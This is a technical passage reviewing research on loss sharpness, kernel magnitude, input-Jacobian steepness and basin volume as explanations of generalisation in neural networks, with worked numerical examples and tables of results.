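The slope inequality gives a bound in terms of the Hessian's trace only for the squared loss at an exact fit. MacDonald and colleagues wanted a link that also covers cross-entropy and the rest of training, so they assumed one without proof. Their working assumption, or ansatz, is that under certain conditions a steeper function makes the loss sharper, and a flatter loss makes the function less steep. The reason is that each term in the kernel's sum over layers contains the steepness of all the later layers. Three other factors affect the sharpness and can make the link fail: the second derivative of the cost, the size of the activations, and the first layer, whose own steepness appears in none of the terms.

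This drawback matters most under cross-entropy, where confident predictions flatten the loss. In a VGG11 network trained on CIFAR-10, label smoothing at first kept both the slope and the sharpness lower, as the ansatz predicts. But over 90 epochs, sharpness collapsed to zero without smoothing as the outputs grew, whereas with smoothing it levelled off above zero. The input Jacobian collapsed as well, because MacDonald and colleagues measured it on the predicted probabilities, which barely change with the input once the logits are large. Anyone using the input Jacobian in place of sharpness therefore has to watch for the same damping.

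The effect of the first layer showed up when they repeated an experiment by Ramasinghe and colleagues, in which networks fit eight points in the plane with either a smooth or a wiggly curve. These are averages over ten runs:

| Activation | Fit | Input Jacobian | Sharpness | First-layer norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Smooth | 43 | 9,922 | 9.56 |
| ReLU | Wiggly | 122 | 14,211 | 9.61 |
| Gaussian | Smooth | 84 | 18,354 | 0.56 |
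| Gaussian | Wiggly | 327 | 13,518 | 9.09 |

With ReLU units the smoother fit was flatter, but with Gaussian units it was sharper. The sharpness varied by thousands between runs, so this reversal may be partly chance, but it is also what one would expect from the slope inequality. The kernel must be at least proportional to the square of the slope divided by the first-layer norm, and on these averages that quantity is about 17 times larger for the smooth Gaussian fit. Because the first-layer weights in that fit are so small, the later layers must supply nearly all the steepness, and their steepness contributes to the kernel.

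### Why functions get steeper during training

MacDonald and colleagues also use the ansatz to explain progressive sharpening, the steady rise in sharpness during much of training. Suppose two training inputs are 0.1 apart and their targets are 0 and 1. If the network fits each target to within 0.4, its outputs differ by at least 0.2, so the function must have a slope of at least 2 somewhere between the inputs. A fit to within 0.1 requires a slope of at least 8, and an exact fit requires at least 10. Their theorem turns this into a lower bound on the largest input Jacobian at the training inputs, with a term subtracted for how much the Jacobian varies nearby. The bound rises as the loss falls, and the ansatz implies that sharpness should rise too.

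To test this, they trained VGG11 and ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with full-batch gradient descent and smoothed the labels by different amounts, which moves the targets closer together. More smoothing led to smaller increases in both slope and sharpness. Less damping from confident predictions would have made the sharpness increase more, so the result gives some support to their account.

It also fits Cohen and colleagues' observation that sharpening is weaker in wide networks. The slope of a linear model f(x) = wx can go from 0 to 100 during training while its kernel stays at x². A very wide network is close to linear in its weights, so it can also become steeper without its kernel changing much.

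### Which measure tracks the generalisation gap

MacDonald and colleagues proved a bound on test error that contains the input Jacobian directly. Suppose the network fits the training data exactly and every new input is within δ of a training input. Between the two inputs, the target and the learned function can each change by at most δ times their steepest slope. The average error is therefore at most

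δ · (L\* + maxᵢ (‖Jf(xᵢ)‖ + Vᵢ))

where L\* is the steepest slope of the target, Jf(xᵢ) is the input Jacobian at training input i, and Vᵢ is the most that this Jacobian varies within a distance δ of that input. If δ is 0.1, the target's slope is at most 1, the learned slope at the training inputs is at most 5 and each Vᵢ is at most 2, the average error is at most 0.8.

Many generalisation bounds shrink like 1/√n, so quadrupling the data halves them. This bound shrinks only as fast as δ, which falls very slowly when the data have many dimensions. Its advantage is that it needs no measure of how many functions the network could represent, a quantity that makes most bounds useless for large networks. But it is only as good as the estimate of Vᵢ, which MacDonald and colleagues did not compute. If a function levels off at every training input and rises steeply in between, Jf(xᵢ) is small and only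 Vᵢ reflects the risk of poor generalisation.

In their main experiments, they compared the input Jacobian and the sharpness with the generalisation gap. They trained ResNet18 and VGG11 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with SGD, at constant learning rates from 0.001 to 0.1 and batch sizes from 64 to 1,024. Larger learning rates mostly led to lower sharpness, a smaller input Jacobian and a smaller gap. Larger batches mostly increased all three.

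ResNet18 was an exception at the highest learning rate, where larger batches reduced the input Jacobian while the generalisation gap grew. This happened on both datasets but not with VGG11. MacDonald and colleagues suspect that the Jacobian had begun to vary more between the training images, so that its values at those images underestimated the function's steepest slope. This is a guess until someone measures the variation.

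They saw a clearer difference between the two measures when they changed the regularisation, meaning any technique that discourages overfitting. They tried label smoothing, data augmentation, mixup (which trains on blends of two images) and sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which computes each update from the gradient at a nearby point of higher loss. All four reduced the input Jacobian, at least at moderate strength, but only SAM also consistently reduced sharpness. The input Jacobian tracked the generalisation gap much better than sharpness did, although with stronger mixup or augmentation the Jacobian rose again without a matching rise in the gap. This may be because they measured it only on unmodified images, which then made up less of the training data.

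In 2023, Lee, Park and Lee proposed penalising the size of the parameter Jacobian during training, which amounts to penalising the trace of the kernel. MacDonald and colleagues compared this with a penalty on the input Jacobian in networks trained at a small learning rate. As either penalty became stronger, both the input Jacobian and the generalisation gap shrank. Deliberately shrinking the kernel therefore seems to make the function smoother and help on new data. But when two ordinary networks differ in kernel size, the one with the larger kernel may not generalise worse, because the difference may come from their activations.

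### Sharper minima that generalise better

Weight decay gives the clearest case of sharper minima generalising better. Granziol (2020), in *Flatness is a False Friend*, argued that under cross-entropy, solutions with low loss and large weights should have a small Hessian. Weight decay keeps weights smaller, so networks trained with it should end in sharper minima than networks trained without it. Granziol found that they did, and that they also generalised better, in models ranging from logistic regression to wide residual networks, on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-100.

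A simple case is logistic regression with a single weight w and logit wx, trained on one example at x = 1 with a positive label. Suppose training reaches w = 10 without weight decay and w = 2 with it.

| Weight | Slope of the logit | Kernel | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 0.000045 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.105 |

In this model, weight decay makes the function five times less steep but the loss more than two thousand times sharper, and it leaves the kernel unchanged. Sharpness is therefore a misleading measure of the function's steepness here, and the kernel's magnitude gives no information about it.

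MacDonald and colleagues reproduced the effect with ResNet18. Without weight decay, SGD reached almost zero loss and almost zero sharpness, but the input Jacobian and the generalisation gap were relatively large. They argue that weight decay stops the logits from growing without limit, which keeps the curvature of the cost from vanishing. They say it also limits how much each layer can stretch its input, which keeps the function smoother. In a deep network, smaller weights would usually make the kernel smaller too, so Granziol's result counts against sharpness under cross-entropy more than against the kernel.

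### Stable minima with a single input

Since 2024, several papers have asked whether being stable under gradient descent is enough for a minimum to generalise. The clearest positive answer is for two-layer ReLU networks whose input is a single number. Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks*, start from an inequality that Mulayoff and colleagues had proved in 2021. For any weights that compute a function f,

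(top eigenvalue of Θ(X, X))/n ≥ 1 + 2 ∫ |f″(x)| g(x) dx

For a piecewise linear function, the integral adds up the change in slope at each bend, weighted by g. Unlike the slope inequality, this bound does not contain the norm of the first layer, so rescaling the weights cannot weaken it. A straight line has no bends, so the bound takes its trivial value of 1, however steep the line is.

The weight g depends on how many training inputs lie on each side of a bend and how far away they are. For inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, it is about 0.14 at the centre and 0.00017 at x = 0.9. If the slope rises from 0 to 100 at a bend in the centre, the top eigenvalue divided by n must therefore be at least 29, whereas the same bend at x = 0.9 requires only at least 1.03. At an exact fit, this quantity is the sharpness, which the learning rate η limits to 2/η. A single central bend can therefore change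 the slope by at most about 14 with η = 0.4, and by at most about 700 with η = 0.01.

A function that fits noisy labels exactly must bend many times. Suppose the true function is zero and the labels are pure noise of size σ. Neighbouring inputs are about 2/n apart, so an exact fit needs slopes of order σn that keep changing sign, and n such changes in slope add up to order σn². Qiao and colleagues proved that, with high probability, every exact fit has a sharpness of at least this order. For 1,000 examples with σ = 1, gradient descent can stay at such a fit only if the learning rate is around one in a million or less, ignoring constants. In this setting, the first three claims of the argument together form a theorem: a function that memorises noise needs a huge kernel, the kernel makes the minimum sharp, and gradient descent cannot stay there with a larger learning rate.

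Gradient descent at an ordinary learning rate must therefore leave some training error, and Qiao and colleagues extended the inequality to such solutions. They proved that the generalisation gap of any stable solution, measured away from the ends of the data, goes to zero as n grows. If the solution also fits the noisy labels at least as well as the true function does, and its weights stay within a fixed limit, its squared error against the true function shrinks roughly like n^(−4/5), which is close to the best possible rate. Methods with a fixed kernel, including infinitely wide networks, can do no better than n^(−2/3) in the worst case. The theorem does not guarantee that training finds such a solution, although it did in their experiments. Too high a learning rate also does harm, because it rules out functions with enough bends to match the target.

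### Stable minima with many inputs

The guarantee becomes very weak in higher dimensions. In *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality*, Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2025) considered inputs spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball. The generalisation gap of stable solutions still goes to zero, but in the worst case no faster than n^(−2/(d+1)). Halving that quantity takes about 45 times as much data in ten dimensions and more than 10¹⁵ times as much in a hundred. For networks that minimise the loss with weight decay, the gap shrinks roughly as n^(−1/4) or faster, so 16 times as much data halves this bound in any dimension.

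The problem is hidden units that are active only near the surface of the ball. Such a unit affects few training examples, so it adds little to the sharpness even if its weights are large. In ten dimensions, the weight given by g is of order 10⁻¹² for a unit that switches on nine tenths of the way from the centre to the surface. About 65% of the ball's volume lies in that outer tenth, which has room for a great many such units, each active in a different direction.

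Gradient descent does find such solutions. Liang and colleagues trained a network with 2,048 hidden units on 512 noisy examples of a linear function with ten inputs. With a learning rate of 0.9, the sharpness stayed near the stability limit of 2.2, and most units were active on less than a tenth of the data. The squared error against the true function was about 1.1, close to the variance of the noise, so the network had memorised the noise. With weight decay and a learning rate of 0.01, which raises the limit to 200, the error was 0.055.

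Flatness guarantees even less when the data lies on the surface of a sphere. In *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability*, Liang, Cloninger and colleagues (2025) proved that for any n distinct inputs on the unit sphere and any labels of size at most D, even random ones, some two-layer ReLU network with at most n hidden units fits every example exactly with a sharpness of at most 1 + (D² + 2)/n. The 1 comes from the bias added to the output, and without that bias the limit is (D² + 2)/n.

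Suppose a training input x has length 1 and label 1. A plane can cut a small cap around x off the sphere, with no other training input in it. Suppose the plane is 0.99 from the centre and a hidden unit is active only in the cap. If the unit's incoming weights have length 100 and its outgoing weight is 1, its output at x is 100 × 0.01 = 1, which matches the label. The derivatives with respect to the outgoing weight, the incoming weights and the bias each have length 1, so the kernel at x is 3, while the slope of the function there is 100.

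This network is a counterexample to the argument's first claim, because its function is very steep but its kernel is small. It is consistent with the slope inequality because its first-layer weights are large. When each example has its own unit, the gradients of different examples are perpendicular, so the top eigenvalue of the training kernel matrix stays at 3 however many examples there are. The construction fails for one-dimensional inputs, because a ReLU unit is then active on everything to one side of a point and can isolate only the smallest or largest training input.

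Real data may be harder to cut up in this way. Liang and colleagues proved that if the inputs lie on a few flat m-dimensional pieces, the generalisation gap shrinks at least as fast as roughly n^(−1/(2m+4)), whatever the dimension of the surrounding space. In a 50-dimensional experiment with label noise of variance 1, gradient descent memorised the noise when the inputs were on a sphere, and the error was 1.02. When the inputs were on 20 lines, the error was 0.07. They also labelled 30,000 MNIST images and 30,000 random Gaussian inputs with the same rule plus noise. Gradient descent soon fitted the noise on the Gaussian inputs, but on the images it ran for tens of thousands of steps without doing so. All of these networks had only two layers.

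Another approach is to study the flattest possible fit instead of every stable one. In *Flatness and Generalization*, Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar (2026) studied two-layer networks without biases on Gaussian inputs, where the label depends on only a few input directions, and measured flatness by the trace of the Hessian. They proved that for ReLU networks whose hidden units point away from the relevant directions, even the most favourable rescaling leaves the trace about √n times its smallest possible value, where n is the number of examples. With 10,000 examples, the factor is about 100, ignoring constants.

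They also proved that when the label is a sum of functions that each depend on a single direction, any fit whose trace is within a constant factor of the minimum generalises. The result requires almost noiseless labels, with errors below about 0.00007 for 10,000 examples and 20,000 hidden units, again ignoring constants. In their experiments, the flattest solution generalised for most of the activation functions they tried, but failed for ReLU when the label depended on a single direction.

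## Steepness in one direction and the volume of a basin

A minimum can be narrow in two ways. The loss can rise steeply in one direction, which makes the top eigenvalue of the Hessian large, or the region of low loss around the minimum can have a small volume, which depends on all the eigenvalues. The stability limit of gradient descent depends on the steepest direction, but the oldest reasons for expecting wide minima to generalise are about volume.

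A loss with three weights might have an uneven minimum, with curvatures 100, 0.01 and 0.01, and a round one, with a curvature of 1 in every direction. Along a direction with curvature λ, the weights can move √(2ε/λ) before the loss rises by ε. For ε = 0.5, these distances are 0.1, 10 and 10 at the uneven minimum, and 1 in every direction at the round one. The low-loss region around each minimum is an ellipsoid whose volume is proportional to the product of these distances.

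| Minimum | Top eigenvalue | Trace | Relative volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven | 100 | 100.02 | 10 |
| Round | 1 | 3 | 1 |

The uneven minimum is a hundred times as sharp as the round one but has ten times the volume. At a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent can settle only where the sharpness is at most 20, so it would leave the uneven minimum and stay at the round one. This stability limit can therefore steer training towards the smaller basin.

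### Fewer digits for the weights

In *Flat Minima* (1997), Hochreiter and Schmidhuber defined a flat minimum by its volume, as a large connected region of weights in which the error stays roughly constant. Their argument uses the principle of minimum description length, which favours the model that gives the shortest complete description of the data.

Suppose a receiver has some images and a sender wants to send their labels. The sender can transmit a network's weights, then a correction for each label the network gets wrong. If the weights lie in a wide basin, the sender can round them coarsely without adding many corrections. If the message is much shorter than the list of labels, the weights must capture some regularity in the data, and that regularity probably holds for new data too.

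Halving the distance the weights can move along a direction adds one bit to the message. A direction with curvature λ therefore needs ½ log₂ λ more bits than one with curvature 1. At the uneven minimum, the steep direction adds 3.3 bits, but each of the two flat directions removes 3.3, so the message is 3.3 bits shorter than at the round minimum. One very steep direction has little effect on the message's length, since even a curvature of a million adds only 10 bits.

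*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) gives a version of this argument for a whole region of weights. The sender and receiver first agree on a prior, a probability distribution over weights. If the prior is uniform over some large region, the number of bits needed to describe the basin is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of that region's volume to the basin's. Halving the basin's volume therefore adds one bit, whether the basin becomes narrower in one direction or slightly narrower in all of them.

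### A guarantee for noisy weights

PAC-Bayes bounds turn a similar idea into a guarantee about new data. They apply to a network that draws its weights at random from a distribution Q, which may depend on the training data. The prior P may not. If the cost per example lies between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of n training examples,

E_Q[test loss] ≤ E_Q[training loss] + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n)

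KL(Q‖P) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much Q differs from P. Huang and Deng explain that at a flat minimum, Q can spread out widely while the training loss stays low, and a wider Q gives a tighter bound.

In the simplest case, Q adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every trained weight, and P is Gaussian noise of the same size around zero. The divergence is then ‖θ‖²/(2σ²). The noise raises the training loss by about ½σ² Tr H, as *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) notes. More noise therefore makes one term larger and the other smaller. For a network that fits 50,000 examples with ‖θ‖ = 10 and Tr H = 10, taking δ = 0.05:

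| σ | Rise in training loss | Square-root term | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0005 | 2.24 | 2.24 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.53 |

With a trace of 10, the best σ is about 0.13 and gives a bound of 0.26. Raising the trace to 100 lowers the best σ and raises the bound to about 0.55. The best bound grows only as the cube root of the trace.

At an exact fit under the squared loss, Tr H is the trace of the training kernel matrix divided by n, so this argument connects kernel magnitude to generalisation without using the slope of the function. But it gives only an upper bound on the test loss, so a large kernel weakens the guarantee without showing that the network does badly.

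The trace appears in the bound because the noise is equal in all directions. Using more noise in flat directions can tighten the bound. Flatness then enters the bound roughly as ½ Σ log(1 + λᵢ/c), where c depends on the width of the prior and the number of examples. This expression is closer than the trace to the logarithm of a volume.

In a large network, small noise on each weight adds up to a large movement. With a million weights, noise of σ = 0.1 on each one moves the weights a total distance of about 100, which is ten times their distance from zero in this example. The quadratic approximation is unlikely to hold that far out. Keeping the total distance to 1 requires σ = 0.001, but the bound is then above 22, which is uninformative because the loss cannot exceed 1.

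### When the volume is infinite

When a network fits its training data exactly under the squared loss, the Hessian has at most as many non-zero eigenvalues as the training kernel matrix has rows, and the matrix has one row for each output on each example. For 50,000 images in ten classes, that means at most 500,000 non-zero eigenvalues, so with ten million weights the loss is flat to second order in at least 9.5 million directions. A single zero eigenvalue makes the determinant zero and the ellipsoid infinitely long, so *The Local Learning Coefficient* calls the logarithm of the determinant ill-defined for neural networks.

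A basin can extend infinitely far in some directions. Scherlis and Belrose trained a small network on handwritten digits and found that several pixels were blank in every validation image, so the weights attached to those pixels could take any value without affecting its predictions on those images. They therefore replaced volume with the probability that a random initialisation lands in the region where the network's predictions stay close to the trained network's.

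For Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million weights, they estimate this probability at one in 10 to the power of 360 million. That is almost 40 bits per weight, more than the 32 bits that computers commonly use to store one. Either the estimate is still far too low or the trained weights are much larger than typical initial weights.

Estimating a volume in so many dimensions is difficult. The usual method measures how far the weights can move in random directions before the loss crosses a threshold. If two networks had a million copies of each curvature in the two earlier examples, the uneven basin's volume would be larger than the round one's by a factor of 10 to the power of a million. But a typical random direction would leave the low-loss region after 0.17 at the uneven minimum and after 1 at the round one, so the uneven basin would look smaller. The typical distance depends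 on the average eigenvalue, and therefore on the trace, whereas most of the volume lies along rare, long directions that random sampling misses. Scherlis and Belrose reduced this error by sampling flat directions more often.

### Large basins and good networks

Overfitted networks seem to have smaller basins. Scherlis and Belrose trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with an extra loss term that rewarded mistakes on a separate set of images. This "poisoned" network still had a low training loss but generalised worse than a normal one, and its basin had a smaller estimated volume.

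Training on more correctly labelled data can shrink a basin while improving generalisation. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, trained networks on all 60,000 MNIST images and on only 60 of them, then measured the basins of both using the loss on the 60 images. The networks trained on all the images had smaller basins but higher test accuracy, 97.7% compared with 67.5%. Adding wrongly labelled images shrank the basins more than adding the same number of correctly labelled ones. The estimates used 500 random directions, so they probably reflect average curvature more than true volume.

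These results are consistent with the description-length argument. Describing what a network learns from 60,000 images takes more bits than it could save in encoding 60 labels. A learner with only those 60 labels cannot tell the few good small basins from the many bad ones. When Fan and colleagues kept the dataset fixed and varied the batch size, larger basins were associated with better accuracy.

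If volume alone explained generalisation, a solution drawn at random from all those that fit the training data would do about as well as one found by gradient descent. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, tested this on networks whose weights can only be 1 or −1, so that volume is a count of possible settings. With 30 MNIST images, test accuracy was 28.5% for the typical solution and 58.7% for gradient descent. With 600 images, the figures were 75.0% and 88.5%. The difference shrank with more data in most of the networks they tried, but gradient descent stayed ahead in all of them.

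### The rate at which the volume shrinks

Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed for Bayesian models, asks how quickly the volume shrinks as the loss threshold falls. Let V(ε) be the volume of the weights in a bounded region whose loss is within ε of the minimum. For small ε and a smooth enough loss,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^ρ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

The exponent ρ is the learning coefficient (most papers write it as λ), and m is a whole number. For an ordinary bowl in d dimensions, ρ is d/2, and the curvatures affect only the constant c. A smaller ρ means the volume shrinks more slowly, and in the theory this makes the model simpler. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) notes that the exponent also stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of the weights.

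Two minima can have the same Hessian but different ρ. The online post *Why I stopped being into basin broadness* argued that the Hessian mostly contains the same information as the parameter Jacobian, from which the kernel is built. A commenter replied with the example of the loss w^(2k), for which ρ is 1/(2k). Its second derivative at the minimum is zero for every k above 1, so w⁴ and w⁶ have the same Hessian there, although the basin of w⁶ is wider.

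With two weights, the loss L = w₁²w₂² is a useful example. Apart from a factor of 2, it is the loss of the two-weight network f(x) = a·b·x with target 0 at x = 1. It is zero along both axes, so the solutions form a cross. Within the square from −1 to 1, the area with loss at most ε is

4√ε · (1 + ½ log(1/ε))

so ρ = ½ and m = 2. This area shrinks much more slowly than that of a bowl:

| Loss | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.0001 | ε = 0.000001 |
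|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl, w₁² + w₂² | 0.031 | 0.00031 | 0.0000031 |
| Valley, w₂² | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.004 |
| Cross, w₁²w₂² | 1.3 | 0.22 | 0.032 |

As ε falls in this example, the low-loss area slowly concentrates near the point where the two lines cross. A central square with sides a tenth as long contains 42% of it at ε = 10⁻⁶ and 69% at ε = 10⁻¹². A sceptical contributor to the discussion *My impression of singular learning theory* regarded this concentration as the theory's main non-trivial claim, and noted that it concerns the limit of infinite data.

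The network's kernel, a² + b², is zero at the crossing and grows with distance from it, so most of the volume at very low loss is where the kernel is small. But every point on the cross gives the same function, so this concentration of volume does not affect generalisation.

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, extended the description-length argument to such losses. They proved that a code can be longer than the best possible code for the data by as little as ρ log n plus smaller terms. Curvature affects only a term that does not grow with n, but that term can still matter at realistic dataset sizes. For an ordinary bowl, the leading term is ½ log n per weight, or 6.9 for a million examples, and multiplying all the curvatures by 100 adds 2.3 per weight.

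They also rounded the weights of Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and recorded how many levels each weight needed to keep the rise in loss below 0.5. Over much of training, this number grew almost linearly with the estimated learning coefficient. The experiment supports the link between ρ and compressibility, but it did not measure generalisation, and the estimates of ρ depend on the settings of the sampling method. Scherlis and Belrose, by contrast, found that their volumes shrank at the rate of an ordinary bowl. They suspect the cause is their definition of the region or their Gaussian prior.

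Each direction with positive curvature contributes ½ to the exponent, so ρ is at least half the rank of the Hessian. *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (2026) proves an inequality between ρ and this rank. Both depend more on the number of steep directions than on how steep they are.

### Soft rank

Shoham, Mor-Yosef and Avron (2025), in *Flatness After All?*, propose a measure of flatness that counts directions. The soft rank of the Hessian is

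Tr(H(H + γI)⁻¹) = Σᵢ λᵢ/(λᵢ + γ)

where γ is the weight-decay coefficient (λ in their notation). An eigenvalue far above γ adds almost 1, an eigenvalue equal to γ adds ½, and one far below γ adds almost nothing. With γ = 0.1, the soft rank is 1.2 at the uneven minimum and 2.7 at the round one, so the uneven minimum counts as flatter.

A calculation in one direction shows why steepness need not affect the generalisation gap. Suppose the curvature is h, and the gradient varies between examples with variance c. Training on n examples then misses the best weight by about √(c/n)/h. This error raises the expected loss on new data by c/(2nh) and lowers the training loss by the same amount, so the gap is c/(nh). In a well-specified model, c equals h, so the gap is 1/n for any curvature. In a steeper direction, the same error in the weight raises the loss more, but the data also determine the weight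 more precisely, and the two effects cancel. Weight decay of strength γ replaces h in the denominator with h + γ, so the gap becomes h/(n(h + γ)).

For a whole network, the argument requires three conditions:

- The loss is a negative log-likelihood, such as cross-entropy, or the squared loss if the noise on the targets is Gaussian with variance 1.
- The model is calibrated, so that of all the images to which it gives an 80% chance of being a cat, 80% are cats.
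- The model's errors and its confidence are uncorrelated with the first and second derivatives of its outputs with respect to the weights.

Shoham and colleagues proved that n times the expected generalisation gap then tends to the soft rank as n grows, up to an error that vanishes with γ. A soft rank of 500 and 10,000 examples would give a gap of about 0.05. However, the theorem assumes that the network stays fixed as the data grow without limit, and that there is a single best setting of the weights. It does not cover networks with far more weights than examples, or networks that fit noisy labels exactly, because these are not calibrated.

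For uncalibrated classifiers, the soft rank is multiplied by the ratio of the model's squared error to the uncertainty in its predictions. In an overfitted network, this ratio is close to zero on the training data but can be very large on new data, where the network makes confident mistakes, so the ratio cannot be estimated from the training data.

They trained small networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), with images reduced to 7 × 7 grey pixels. They varied the amount of data, weight decay, learning rate and batch size. They computed each measure from the training data, using the Fisher information matrix in place of the Hessian, and then used Kendall's τ to compare each measure with the generalisation gap. τ is 1 if two quantities rank every pair of networks the same way and 0 if they are unrelated.

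| Measure | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|
| Soft rank | 0.84 |
| ½ Σ log(1 + λᵢ/γ) | 0.82 |
| Trace | 0.28 |
| Top eigenvalue | 0.08 |

A τ of 0.84 means the soft rank put 92% of pairs in the right order, compared with 54% for the top eigenvalue. But both successful measures contain γ, which affects the gap directly and which the experiments varied by a factor of ten million. Shoham and colleagues did not include γ by itself among the eight measures they compared, so it is unclear how much of the correlation comes from the curvature.

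For the losses in the theorem, the Fisher matrix is the Gauss-Newton matrix, so under the squared loss the soft rank depends only on the kernel and γ. Suppose γ = 0.001 and the kernel becomes 100 times larger:

| Eigenvalues | Soft rank before | Soft rank after |
|---|---|---|
| 50 equal to 1 | 49.95 | 50.00 |
| 1,000 equal to 0.00001 | 9.9 | 500 |

The large eigenvalues make up almost all of the trace, which rises from 50 to 5,000, but their contribution to the soft rank hardly changes. A larger kernel raises the soft rank only by lifting small eigenvalues towards or past γ. The logarithmic measure responds more, with the contribution of the 50 large eigenvalues rising from 173 to 288, though this is far less than the hundredfold increase in the trace.

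The soft rank would also be a poor way to detect the kernel blow-up in Jacot's rank-1 fits. Even if the kernel of such a fit were large at the training inputs, nearly all of it would lie in one eigenvalue, which adds at most 1 to the soft rank, however large it is. The fit is also far from calibrated, because it is exact on the training data and badly wrong elsewhere. Its generalisation gap would therefore come mainly from the ratio that cannot be computed from the training data.

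## The same function with a larger or smaller kernel

Test error depends only on the function a network computes, whereas the kernel also depends on the weights. In a ReLU network, many different settings of the weights compute the same function, and their kernels can differ by any factor. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017), Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues used this fact to argue that most definitions of flatness cannot explain generalisation. The same objection applies to explaining generalisation by the size of the kernel.

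### Rescaling the layers

Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by ten makes its output ten times larger, and dividing its outgoing weights by ten restores the original function exactly. Likewise, multiplying a whole ReLU layer's weights and biases by any positive number α and dividing the next layer's weights by α leaves every prediction unchanged.

The two-weight network f(x) = a·b·x allows the same change. Moving from a = b = 1 to a = 10 and b = 0.1 keeps the output at x for every input but raises the kernel at x = 1 from 2 to 100.01. If the training target there is 1, both settings fit it exactly, the sharpness rises with the kernel, and the largest stable learning rate falls from 1 to about 0.02.

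In general, rescaling divides the curvature within the first of the two layers by α² and multiplies the curvature within the second by α². In this example, the second derivative with respect to a falls from 1 to 0.01, and the one with respect to b rises from 1 to 100. Dinh and colleagues proved that any minimum with a non-zero Hessian has an equivalent minimum whose top eigenvalue exceeds any chosen bound. The trace can also grow without limit. A network that generalises well can therefore have a larger kernel than one that generalises badly, only because of how its weights are scaled.

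Measuring a minimum's width by volume has a similar problem. In the two-weight network, the output at x = 1 is within 0.01 of the target on a strip between the curves ab = 0.99 and ab = 1.01. The strip narrows as a grows, but its area between a = 1 and a = 10 is about 0.046, and each further tenfold increase in a adds the same area, so the total is infinite. Dinh and colleagues proved that, in a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the region of nearly equal loss around any minimum has infinite volume unless all the weights in one layer are zero.

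Sharpness can also be defined as the largest rise in loss within a fixed distance of the minimum. At a = 0.01 and b = 100, reducing a by 0.01 sets the output to zero for every input, so this measure also depends on the scaling. Dinh and colleagues could not find a similar problem when the search for the largest rise covers only a random subset of directions.

Rescaling never changes the number of non-zero eigenvalues of the Hessian, but in a deep network it can make most of them large. If the Hessian has rank 500 and the smallest layer has 100 weights, rescaling can push at least 400 eigenvalues above any chosen bound at the same time.

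### The smallest kernel for a function

Rescaling can make the kernel of the two-weight network at x = 1 arbitrarily large, but never smaller than 2|ab|, because a² + b² ≥ 2|ab|. Since ab is the slope of the function, this lower bound depends only on the function. Similarly, if two neighbouring layers of a ReLU network contribute k₁ and k₂ to Θ(x, x), rescaling changes their sum to k₁/α² + k₂α², which is never below 2√(k₁k₂).

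Rescaling the weights therefore refutes the claim that a large kernel implies a bad function, because it can give a good function a large kernel too. It cannot refute the converse, that a bad function needs a large kernel, if the proof covers every setting of the weights that computes the function, since those settings include the rescaled ones.

However, some functions that generalise poorly can be computed with a small kernel. In the memorising network of Liang, Cloninger and colleagues, a hidden unit with incoming weights of length 100 and an outgoing weight of 1 had a slope of 100 but a kernel of only 3 at the training input it isolated. Rescaling the unit so that both lengths are 10 leaves the function unchanged and raises the kernel at that input to about 200. A lower bound that holds for all weights computing this function therefore cannot exceed 3 at that input, but a bound that holds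 only when the weights are not too large or unequal can be much higher. Jacot's bound for rank-1 fits is conditional in this way, since it weakens as the weight norm grows.

Even the balanced version of the memorising network need not be sharp. With 1,000 training inputs and a separate unit for each, the gradients are perpendicular and the sharpness is only about 0.2. The trace of the Hessian is about 200, so a method that penalises the trace would be more likely than plain gradient descent to avoid this solution.

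The floor also depends on how the network stores its weights. Weight normalisation writes each weight vector as w = s·v/‖v‖, and training adjusts the scale s and the vector v. Doubling v leaves w unchanged but divides the part of the kernel that comes from v by four, so repeated doubling brings that part as close to zero as we like. Dinh and colleagues point out that a suitable change of coordinates can make any minimum sharper or flatter, and that the steepness of a function likewise depends on the units of its inputs. Any floor under the kernel therefore depends on the architecture and the choice of coordinates as well as the function.

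### Which scalings does training reach?

Rescaled weights would matter less if training never reached them. Shoham and colleagues argue that weight decay rules out extreme rescalings, because it adds a penalty to the training loss, and rescaling changes that penalty. In the two-weight network, the penalty is proportional to a² + b², so it is about 50 times larger at (10, 0.1) than at (1, 1). Among weights with ab = 1, the penalty is smallest where a and b have equal size.

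Weight decay can take a long time to balance the layers, though. Near an exact fit, it multiplies the difference a² − b² by about 1 − 2ηγ at each step. With a learning rate η of 0.01 and a weight decay γ of 0.001, halving the difference takes about 35,000 steps.

Without weight decay, gradient descent with small steps almost preserves a² − b², so training does little to change how balanced the layers are. For example, with a = 10, b = 0 and a learning rate of 0.01, the output is 0 and the error is −1, so the first step leaves a at 10 and raises b to 0.1. The network now fits the target exactly, so training stops with a kernel of 100.01.

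A larger learning rate limits the imbalance. At a rate of 0.1, gradient descent can settle only where the kernel is at most 20. For a line of slope 1, neither weight can then be larger than about 4.5. The learning rate therefore excludes strongly rescaled copies of good functions as well as functions that need a large kernel.

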